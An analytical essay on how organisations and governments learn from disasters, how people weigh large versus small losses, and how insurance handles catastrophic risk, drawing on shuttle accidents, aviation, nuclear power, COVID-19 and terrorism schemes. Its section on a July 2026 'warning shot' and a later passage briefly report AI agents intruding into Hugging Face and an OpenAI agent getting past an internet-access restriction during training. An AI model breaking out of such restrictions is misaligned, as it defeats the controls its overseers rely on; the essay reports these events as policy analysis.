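Organisations might remember better than villages because they keep records. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied how well organisations learn and remember, using more than 4,600 attempts to launch rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they found that organisations with past failures were less likely to fail again. They also estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent from successes. At those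 rates, organisations lose half of what they learn from a failure in about six years, and half of what they learn from a success in under eight months.

These figures may partly reflect the statistical method. Even if rockets failed purely at random, the number of past successes would rise between failures while the number of past failures stayed the same, and each such run would end in a failure. A standard regression on both counts would therefore tend to find that past successes make failure more likely and past failures make it less likely. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* demonstrates this with 1,000 sets of random data, most of which appeared to show significant learning although they contained none. The paper lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that used the standard method, but does not reanalyse their launches. Their model lets old experience fade, which may reduce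 the problem. Using a method that avoids the error, the paper found little evidence that liver transplant teams learned from failed operations.

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler, examines what organisations do after a failure rather than whether they fail again. The researchers developed their theory from NASA's two space shuttle disasters and tested it on 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), these companies then applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles about new clinical trials. Over time the effect wore off and their attention returned to new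 products. The researchers blame staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives, pressure from investors and the complacency that follows a long period without errors.

Patents and articles measure attention, though, and regulators may have demanded some of the extra testing. The study gives good evidence that companies' priorities swing back, but it shows less clearly how much more dangerous their drugs then became.

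### From attention to a new rule

Governments also respond to disasters without learning much from them. The political scientist Thomas Birkland gives several examples in The Society Pages. Congress passed the Patriot Act soon after the attacks of September 2001 without any real analysis of what had gone wrong. It created the Department of Homeland Security two days before it set up the commission to investigate the attacks. In other cases, investigators do careful work and nobody acts on it. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that officials often write "lessons learned" reports mainly to prove that they have done something.

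A disaster gives people a chance to get proposals they already had adopted, whether or not those proposals fit the disaster. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland says the conditions for turning awareness into policy include existing policy ideas, media attention, a problem that matters to much of the public, and groups that campaign on it. He also finds that lessons from one disaster can displace those of another. After 2001 the American government reorganised its emergency services around terrorism, which seems to have weakened its response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

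Case studies like these favour disasters that became famous. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) instead compared 85 countries that had scored their own progress on 22 measures to protect against natural disasters between 2007 and 2015. Countries that had suffered more than usual did not report more progress, whether the researchers counted events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. The scores are self-reported, and eight years is a short time for some reforms. Even so, 63 of the countries reported progress, so many governments seem to have improved their policies without an unusually bad disaster to prompt them.

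### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, and some had argued against launching that morning. NASA redesigned the joint, which never failed again, and created a new safety office.

The shuttle then flew 87 times without losing a crew. In 1995 a review for NASA called it a mature and reliable system. NASA cut the programme's workforce by about two-fifths between 1993 and 2002. By the 3/n rule, 87 safe flights were still consistent with a risk of about one in 30 per flight.

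On many of those flights, pieces of insulating foam fell off the fuel tank. One hit a booster rocket during the launch of Atlantis in October 2002. NASA did little to follow it up because the mission counted as a success, according to Desai in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Three months later, foam punched a hole in Columbia's wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people.

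The board that investigated the loss of Columbia found that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. As with Challenger's seals, managers had come to treat a fault as normal because it had recurred so often without a disaster, and safety staff still lacked the independence to stop them. Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA still knew how to build a sound joint, but it had forgotten, or had never really accepted, that repeated damage was a reason to stop flying.

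Birkland uses the Columbia board as an example of real learning, because NASA changed its inspections and its treatment of foam in response. The shuttle made 22 more flights, all safe, before NASA retired it in 2011. Those flights are too few to show how much safer the changes made the shuttle, since 22 safe flights are consistent with a risk of up to about one in eight per flight.

### Two industries that kept learning

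Commercial aviation has the best long record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger's chance of dying each time they boarded a plane fell from one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022 (MIT News, *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*). The later figure excludes deaths from COVID-19 caught on board.

Flying is still getting safer, though progress has become harder to measure. According to the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), there was one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016 and one per 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 49 fatal accidents from 2021 to 2025 instead of about 30. That difference is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce.

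The lessons have not reached every country. In Barnett and Reig Torra's lowest group of countries, passengers were over 36 times as likely to die as in the top group. IATA found that governments had completed only 63 percent of the accident reports that international rules required for 2019 to 2023. The figure for Africa, which has the highest accident rate, was 19 percent. However, the former Soviet countries in the Commonwealth of Independent States completed the most reports and still had more accidents per flight than the world average, so completing reports does not by itself guarantee a low accident rate.

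American nuclear operators, by contrast, set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island to inspect and rate their plants. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) says the presidential inquiry recommended it, but Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says the companies incorporated it before the inquiry reported. An early account published by the National Academies supports the second version and attributes the proposal to an industry committee.

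INPO's inspectors include people who have run reactors. They keep their reports confidential, but they can take complaints to a company's board, and their pressure can lead a plant to shut down. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, a typical plant shut down automatically seven times a year in the 1980s and not at all thirty years later. The slides attribute the drop to INPO and self-regulation, but stricter federal rules and longer experience must have helped too. INPO did not prevent the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

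The airline and nuclear industries both have permanent investigators. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can check years after a plane crash whether its recommendations were followed, whereas the boards that studied the two shuttle accidents disbanded after they reported. Airlines and reactors also regularly have smaller failures to learn from. Only eight of the 51 airline accidents that IATA counted in 2025 were fatal, and the most common kinds included planes striking the runway with their tails. The shuttle flew fewer than five times a year on average, so it had few flights that could reveal such problems.

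The companies also had reasons to care about each other's mistakes. A crash at one airline can frighten passengers away from the others. An NRC document notes that nuclear companies recognised that each one's actions affected them all. Jack Devanney, a critic of the regulator, says the reason is financial, because federal law makes operators share the cost of a large accident and a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

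Any selection of successful cases will have something in common, so these similarities prove little by themselves. The experience of offshore oil is at least consistent with them. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the presidential commission considered INPO as a model. But oil companies do not pay for each other's spills, and they set up their safety centre within their own lobbying organisation.

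### The argument over COVID-19

South Korea shows that a small outbreak can prepare a country for a large one. In 2015 a coronavirus called MERS killed 38 people there, partly because hospitals could not test for it quickly. The government changed the law so that it could approve tests in an emergency, and in February 2020 it used this power to approve a COVID-19 test within weeks of the country's first case.

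The United States also had a warning in the 2009 flu pandemic, when it handed out about 85 million high-quality masks from its national stockpile. It largely failed to replace them. The Global Health Security Index still ranked it first in the world for preparedness in October 2019, and over a million Americans then died of COVID-19. This is a reason for caution about any study that measures learning by policy scores.

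People disagree about whether the world is better prepared for a pandemic than it was before Covid-19. Scientists developed an authorised vaccine less than a year after the virus was sequenced, and they could do it again with the same technology. Many cities have learned to track infections through sewage. In May 2025 the member countries of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement. It will take effect only after countries agree on an annex about sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines made from them, and after sixty countries ratify the agreement.

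Other changes point the opposite way. In August 2025 the American government cancelled 22 vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, that used the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. The government also left the WHO in January 2026. More than half of American states have passed laws that limit the emergency powers of health officials. Supporters would say these laws are also a lesson of the pandemic, because closing schools and businesses did serious harm.

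Investigators also have not established how the pandemic began. China has not released all the evidence they asked for, so they cannot say whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. The two explanations call for different precautions. Aviation investigators rarely leave such a basic question open, and when they do, another accident may help them answer it. Pandemics are too rare for anyone to count on that. The evidence so far suggests that societies have come out of COVID-19 with better tools but less agreement about how to use them.

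### Was July 2026 a useful warning shot?

People who worry about advanced AI often expect good policy to follow a "warning shot", a failure frightening enough to make governments act but small enough to survive. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July is the closest thing so far to a test of this expectation.

The attack drew attention. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. On 30 September an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the main AI companies. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so not every inquiry since July should be counted as a response to the attack.

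New rules have been weaker. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it accurately in its title. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, similar to the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

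The main binding laws predate the attack. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both passed in 2025, and the New York law takes effect in January 2027. In Europe, a law came into force eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, but legislators had agreed on it before the disclosure. The British government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on the most advanced models. A week later, a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive one.

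By early October, the incident had brought attention and voluntary promises but no new federal law. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a warning shot is enough, since Congress took twelve years after the Oklahoma City bombing to act on fertiliser sales. A fast law can also be a poor sign of learning, as the Patriot Act shows.

Most of Birkland's conditions were present, including campaign groups and proposals written years earlier. AI has fewer of the features that kept the aviation and nuclear power industries learning. It has plenty of small failures to study, but no permanent public investigator has the right to examine them. The outsiders who investigated the July attack needed OpenAI's consent. AI companies have some common interest in safety, because one company's accident can bring rules for all of them, and OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September.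 But they do not share the cost of each other's accidents as reactor operators do, and they gain customers by releasing a better model first.

It is too early to know whether the accord's auditors will see enough to find serious problems, whether companies will keep their promises when a rival is about to overtake them, or whether the risk has fallen. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past a restriction on its internet access during training, and the company stopped the run. This repeated part of July's failure, but the response was quicker. As with pilots' reports, a rising count of such incidents could mean that the danger has grown or only that detection has improved.

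## Do people tolerate many small losses more than one large loss?

Catastrophe aversion is a preference for many small losses over one large loss with the same expected total. News coverage doesn't establish that people have this preference, because it only shows what gets attention. A plane crash that kills 200 people can lead the news for days, although about as many people die on American roads every two days. What people fear, what they choose and what regulators require can all differ, so evidence about one may mislead us about the others.

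### Accepting a risk and fearing it

In *Social Benefit Versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used behaviour to estimate how much risk people accept. He assumed that society had already found, by trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance between the dangers and benefits of familiar activities. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with each activity's estimated benefit in dollars. He concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. He also found that the accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

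Starr assumes that people find the risks they put up with acceptable, but they may not know the danger or may have no safer alternative. He also counts deaths the same way whether they happen together or separately, so his measure cannot show whether people are more averse to one large loss than to many small ones.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about the risks and benefits of various activities and technologies. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), using 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. One group ranked 30 activities and technologies by the risk of dying from them. They gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so something twice as risky got 20. Another group scored benefits in the same way. Everyone then rated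 each activity on nine seven-point scales, including how voluntary, new and controllable its risks were and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers.

Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and the 1978 researchers reduced them to two factors. The first, dread, combined a gut feeling of fear with the likelihood that an accident would be fatal and kill many people. The second, unfamiliarity, covered risks that were new, delayed, involuntary or poorly understood. Both factors still explained the ratings in 2013, but dread had more influence than before.

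| Activity (2013 ratings) | Perceived risk | Kills many at once (1–7) | Dread (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Smoking | 56 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Surgery | 45 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

Participants tended to dread activities that could kill many people at once, but they also dreaded surgery, which kills one patient at a time. They thought airliners and nuclear plants were equally likely to kill many people at once, but rated flying as less risky than driving. They also rated nuclear power as much less voluntary and much newer than flying, so the size of a possible accident may explain only part of people's fear of nuclear power.

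Participants also said how much safer each activity would have to be. In 1978 they wanted the largest reductions for the activities they thought riskiest, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no clear relationship in 2013. Some of the 2013 averages are hard to believe. Participants apparently wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer but were fairly content with the risks of smoking. At most, these answers suggest that fearing something does not reliably predict wanting tighter rules for it.

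### Driving instead of flying

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated how many of them died because they drove instead. For his baseline, he took the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine, because crashes in the months before the attacks had been slightly above that average. Over the twelve months from October 2001, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that makes 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

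The timing supports him. Miles driven rose by 0.9 percent a year before the attacks and by about 3 percent in the year after them. The increase was largest on rural interstate highways in the first three months. Driving and fatal crashes then returned to normal.

But the extra driving seems too small to account for all the deaths. Two percent more driving, at the usual death rate, would add about 840 deaths to the usual 42,000 or so a year. Either the extra journeys were unusually dangerous, or the remaining deaths had some other cause. Gigerenzer acknowledges that his method cannot rule out other explanations.

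Fear also did not have the same effect everywhere. After bombs killed about 200 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic and fatal crashes fell. The Max Planck Society's *More traffic deaths in wake of 9/11* (2012) describes a later comparison of American states by Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier. They found that driving increased more in states close to New York, but the number of cars and highways per person mattered more. So people's choices depended on the available alternatives as well as fear.

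### How regulators limit large accidents

Regulators who want to limit large accidents often use a chart called an FN curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both axes are usually logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. The regulator draws a limit line across the chart and checks whether a site's curve rises above it.

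In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive set its limit at a single point: a major industrial site's risk is intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds one in 5,000 a year. The figure came from a study of the refineries and gas stores around Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger there, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, so the criterion reflects one government's decision about one place.

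The Dutch limit is a line, F = 0.001/N². TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an online engineering textbook, explains that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. If the exponent were 1 instead of 2, it would only have to be ten times less likely, which the textbook calls risk-neutral. Analysts commonly extend the British point into a line with an exponent of 1, as in this table.

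| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended in proportion | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

Suppose a company can store a dangerous gas in one large depot or ten small ones. The large depot has a one in a million chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people. Each small depot has a one in 200,000 chance of an accident that kills ten. On average, the large depot would kill one person every 10,000 years, and the small depots together would kill one every 2,000 years. Both plans easily meet the British limit. Under the Dutch rule, which applies to each site separately, the large depot's risk is ten times too high, while each small depot is at half its limit. The Dutch rule therefore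 favours the small depots, even though they would kill five times as many people on average.

In practice, regulators apply both limits flexibly. Dutch authorities may approve a site above the line if they justify the decision, and they must also justify approving one below it. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, HSE's policy was not to force companies to reduce a risk if the only problem was the number of people one accident could kill. The Dutch government has not given extra weight to accidents with many deaths for every type of danger. *How safe is safe enough?* notes that cost-benefit studies for flood defences count each death equally, however many people die in the same flood.

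### Do people want this trade?

TU Delft's textbook says public aversion to large death tolls was the reason for the steeper line. Researchers who have tested for this aversion mostly haven't found it.

Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes studied this question for the London Underground, where a fire at King's Cross station had killed 31 people in 1987. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995), they asked people to compare preventing deaths in one large accident with preventing a similar number in separate small ones. Most did not give priority to preventing the large accident. However, people valued preventing a death on the Underground about 50 percent more than preventing one on the roads, perhaps because passengers have little control over a train.

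Christoph Rheinberger gave ordinary people and professionals who manage hazards a series of choices involving between one and 100 possible deaths. He reports in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (2010) that neither group avoided the rarer, larger accidents. One possible reason is that many people will gamble to avoid a certain loss. If one option kills one person every year and the other has a 1 percent chance each year of killing 100, the expected number of deaths is the same, but the second option has a 99 percent chance that nobody dies this year.

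These experiments used hypothetical choices, and people might react differently to real deaths. They also described accidents from which any country would recover. The results are good evidence against using public opinion to justify the Dutch line for chemical plants, but they do not show how people would choose if the larger loss could destroy their society.

Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had already offered another explanation for the strong reaction to some accidents. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) examined models that estimate the social cost of an accident by raising the number of deaths to some power. They argued that no formula based only on the number of deaths would work, because people also treat an accident as a signal of future trouble. A train crash with a familiar cause may kill many people without making the public think trains are more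 dangerous. The accident at Three Mile Island did little direct harm to the public but made people think reactors were more dangerous than they had believed.

This reaction can be reasonable. People can learn more from a failure in a poorly understood technology than from another failure in a familiar one, so it deserves more investigation even if nobody dies. The AI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is a clear example. People can also misread what a failure reveals, and their reactions may be costly. Most early deaths do not happen in disasters, and *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 1993) asks whether officials spend too much effort on nuclear power and chemical disasters and too little on cars, diet and smoking.

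### Fairness can make catastrophes more likely

Even people who dislike large accidents may support policies that make such accidents more likely. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that wanting to share risk fairly can conflict with avoiding catastrophe.

Suppose two workers must do a dangerous job. One of them can take a 20 percent risk of death while the other stays safe, or each can take an independent 10 percent risk. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way.

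| Arrangement | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker takes the whole risk | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| The workers share it equally | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Sharing the risk replaces a 2 percent chance of one death with a 1 percent chance of two deaths and a 1 percent chance of none. Someone who prefers to share the risk and judges outcomes only by the number of deaths must therefore prefer an even chance of two deaths or none to one certain death. Catastrophe aversion requires the opposite preference. Keeney proved that the same conflict arises with larger groups.

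People can avoid the contradiction by caring about how the risk was shared as well as how many people died. They can then say that the equal arrangement is fairer and still regret its higher chance of a double death. But they cannot express both concerns in a single formula based on the number of deaths. Slovic and his colleagues reach the same conclusion for a different reason.

### When recovery itself is at risk

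None of this makes it irrational to fear a loss that would prevent recovery. Suppose an island depends on ten fishing boats. In one case, the islanders lose one boat every year and replace it with money earned by the other nine. In another, they have a one-in-ten chance each year of losing all ten boats in a storm, after which they could not afford new ones. The expected loss in the first year is one boat in both cases. But in the first case, nine boats can keep fishing indefinitely, while in the second, all ten fish for an average of nine years before a storm ends fishing permanently.

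An islander who cares only about her total catch should choose the steady losses over the storm, even if she doesn't especially dislike large losses, because the storm also takes away all later catches. Ruin deserves extra caution for the same reason.

This argument does not support the Dutch line for ordinary accidents. The line requires the same extra caution when a possible death toll rises from ten to 100 as when it rises from 1,000 to 10,000, although the Netherlands could recover from any of these losses. If the concern is recovery, the limit should become much stricter near the point where the country might fail to recover. That point depends on what survives as well as how many people die.

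Most people do not seem to consider whether humanity could recover from a catastrophe unless something prompts them to. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people in Britain and the United States to compare a catastrophe that killed most of humanity with one that killed everyone. People wanted to prevent extinction, but most did not consider it uniquely bad compared with a disaster that allowed recovery. More people considered it uniquely bad when asked to think about the long-term consequences. The researchers concluded that people had mostly been thinking about the immediate deaths. The public may therefore give too little weight to losing the chance to recover, even if it gives too much to some frightening accidents.

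### How the public rates AI

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Fifty-seven percent rated AI's risks to society as high, and 25 percent rated its benefits as high. In an earlier Pew survey, only 15 percent of AI experts were more concerned than excited.

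A YouGov poll in June 2025 found that 43 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. But in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that participants were more concerned about present problems, such as bias and misinformation, than about a future catastrophe (*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, 2025). Reading about catastrophic risks increased participants' concern about those risks without reducing their concern about present harms.

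These answers do not show that people would accept a catastrophe to avoid the smaller harms. Someone may worry less about a catastrophe because they think it is unlikely, even if they agree it would be far worse. The surveys also came before the Hugging Face intrusion, which may have changed how likely people think a serious loss of control is.

Support for AI rules was more common than fear of extinction. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. People can support such rules for many reasons, including privacy, so the result does not show how much they would give up to prevent a catastrophe.

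People's use of AI does not show that they accept its risks. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and Starr might have counted this as evidence of acceptance. But a skier can avoid the danger of skiing by staying at home, whereas a person who stops using ChatGPT is still exposed to almost all the danger of an AI catastrophe. People can therefore sensibly use it even if most of them think that companies are taking too large a risk.

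## Who pays when the worst case is too large to insure?

Insurance covers the losses from errors, so people can keep learning by trial and error. A bakery that burns down can reopen because thousands of other bakeries have each paid a little towards the cost. Insurers also see far more failures than any one customer, so they can find out which precautions work and charge less to people who take them. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in Connecticut in 1866 when boilers often exploded, sent engineers to inspect the ones it insured.

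Insurance can also make people careless, so most policies make the customer pay part of each loss. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers do less to improve safety than their supporters claim. For example, if an insurer pays for safety research, its rivals may use the results for free.

### What makes a risk insurable

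Baruch Berliner listed nine conditions for a risk to be insurable in *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). Losses should happen by chance and independently of each other. There should be enough of them to estimate how often they occur, the average loss should be moderate, and the insurer must be able to survive the largest. Customers shouldn't be able to hide how risky they are or cause losses on purpose. The premium has to be affordable, and the cover has to be high enough to be worth buying. The law and public policy have to allow the insurance.

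Independence matters so much because it affects how much money an insurer must keep in reserve. In the earlier example, 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance a year of a computer failure. Suppose each failure costs $1 million. The insurer wants enough money to pay every claim in all but one year in a thousand, and its investors want 8 percent a year on the capital they put at risk.

| | Failures are independent | All 1,000 fail together |
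|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money needed to pay claims | about $21 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed beyond average claims | about $11 million | $990 million |
| Yearly premium per company | about $10,900 | about $89,000 |

The expected loss is the same, but the shared failure requires 90 times as much capital and makes the insurance eight times as expensive. Few companies would pay $89,000 a year to cover a loss that averages $10,000 a year. Insuring more companies reduces the extra capital per company only if they fail independently. With 100,000 companies, it falls to about $1,000 per company in that case, but stays at $990,000 if they fail together.

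Insurers can still cover a shared loss of $1 billion by passing parts of it to reinsurers around the world, which also cover unrelated risks such as earthquakes and hurricanes. But the broker Aon put the capital of all reinsurers at about $715 billion at the end of 2024, a fifth of the $3.5 trillion loss in the Lloyd's cyberattack scenario. Governments sometimes provide a state backstop, a promise to pay for losses beyond what private insurers can or will cover.

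### Reactors

In 1957 an American government study estimated that a severe reactor accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers were willing to cover $60 million. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and promised $500 million of public money on top of the private insurance.

As more companies built reactors, they took over the government's layer for large plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current arrangement. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that to the public, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge. With the insurance, this comes to at most about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing more. Congress would decide whether to pay the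 rest, and with what money. Owners can't be charged more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full amount could take over six years.

The scheme worked well at Three Mile Island. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers were ready to pay families' living costs by the time the governor advised pregnant women and young children to leave. Claims and lawsuits cost about $71 million in total, roughly half of what the private insurers had available. For Fukushima, the Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public. It calculates that American operators would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident involving three reactors.

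Critics call the limit a subsidy, because operators don't pay for insurance against the worst accidents. An operator with one reactor would pay only about 1 percent of a $16.3 billion bill, and the other owners would pay nearly all the rest. But the operator would still lose its plant, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. Owners also accept INPO's inspections partly because they share the bill. The law probably encourages safety up to the limit, but it gives the industry no financial reason to treat a $200 billion accident as worse than a $20 billion one.

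The government goes further for the contractors who run its own nuclear sites, and promises to pay their entire liability. The Department of Energy (2023) maintains that this promise supports safety, which is hard to believe of the promise alone. But the department can also fine most of these contractors for breaking safety rules, and their employees can face criminal charges. Those penalties partly replace the fear of paying damages as a reason to be careful.

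### Bombs in London

An IRA bomb at the Baltic Exchange in London in April 1992 caused so much damage that reinsurers stopped covering terrorism in Britain. In 1993, insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a reinsurer that the insurers own. In April of that year, the IRA bombed Bishopsgate, a few streets from the Baltic Exchange.

Pool Re pays when the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism. The table shows who would have paid for a very large attack on 31 March 2026, according to Pool Re's annual report (2026).

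| Layer, from the first loss upwards | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurers' own share | £0.45 billion |
| First part of Pool Re's fund | £0.45 billion |
| Investors in a catastrophe bond, who lose their money if losses are high enough | £0.10 billion |
| Private reinsurers | £2.75 billion |
| Rest of Pool Re's fund | £6.99 billion |
| Premiums that Pool Re has already paid to the Treasury | £2.37 billion |
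| Treasury loan | no limit |

The layers below the loan come to £13.1 billion. In 33 years Pool Re has paid £634 million for 13 attacks and has never needed the loan.

Pool Re pays the Treasury for this protection. In the year to March 2026 it paid half its premiums and a quarter of its surplus, £233 million in all. It has supported discounts for businesses that assess their own security, and its specialists advise the owners of large buildings. But a shopkeeper can do little to stop a bomb in the next street, so terrorism premiums can't reward precautions as directly as boiler insurance premiums do. About 95 percent of small and medium-sized businesses in Britain have no terrorism insurance, so the scheme can't influence them through price.

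Private insurers have been taking back the risk they once refused. Their own share rose from £275 million before April 2025 to £536 million in April 2026. Gallin (2026), in *Pool Re finalises renewal of £2.75bn retrocession placement*, reports that 65 reinsurers now share the £2.75 billion layer, which includes chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. They may have learned to judge these risks better, or they may simply feel safer after many years without an attack on the scale of the early 1990s bombings.

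### Terrorism in the United States

American insurers stopped offering terrorism cover after September 2001, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) the next year. Under the act, commercial property insurers must offer the cover, but customers don't have to buy it (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026).

The Treasury secretary first has to certify an attack as terrorism, which is possible only if insured losses exceed $5 million. Federal payments begin only if losses from certified attacks pass $200 million in a year. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of the premiums it collected the year before for the covered types of insurance. The government pays 80 percent of losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays 20 percent. Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in these premiums and faces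 $700 million in claims. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million, and the government pays $400 million. Neither the government nor insurers have to pay for total losses beyond $100 billion in a year.

Unlike the British Treasury, the American government charges nothing in advance. It recovers some or all of its money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country. Owners of likely targets therefore don't pay the full price of their risk, and the surcharge would fall on careful and careless businesses alike. But a large insurer's deductible can run to billions of dollars, which gives the company good reason not to cover too many buildings in one district.

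TRIA expires at the end of 2027. The House of Representatives voted in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and the Senate passed its own extension to the same year on 28 September. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, notes that the bills differ, so Congress still had to settle on one text. The House bill would raise the certification threshold to $10 million for attacks from 2029, according to BillTrack50's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). No Treasury secretary has certified an attack, so the programme has never paid a claim.

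### Cyberattacks by governments

Insurance policies have long excluded war. When the drug company Merck claimed for about $1.4 billion of damage from NotPetya, its property insurers refused to pay because Russia had launched the malware as part of its conflict with Ukraine. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023, finding that the exclusion did not cover a cyberattack on a company far from any fighting. The parties settled in January 2024.

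From 31 March 2023, Lloyd's of London required the cyber policies sold in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function or defend itself. A policy can still cover an attack by government hackers on one company, because the exclusion is for attacks that hit so much of a country that very many customers would claim at once.

Excluding state-backed cyberattacks from insurance policies protects insurers from a loss they might not survive, but leaves customers exposed when they are least able to get help elsewhere. It also makes payment depend on who carried out an attack, which governments may take months to announce and may never prove. Neither Britain nor the United States has a backstop designed for such losses. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) covers some cyberattacks, but only if the Treasury certifies them as terrorism.

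Governments can still step in without a scheme. After the 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help the carmaker support its suppliers. The company had reportedly not finished buying cyber insurance. Improvised rescues like this avoid the cost of a permanent scheme, but they let companies benefit without having paid premiums or met security standards.

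### Insurers step back from AI

Ordinary liability and property policies may already cover some harm from AI because nobody thought to exclude it. Fenwick's *End Silent AI* compares this with "silent cyber". Older policies covered computer attacks by accident until insurers excluded them and sold separate policies for them.

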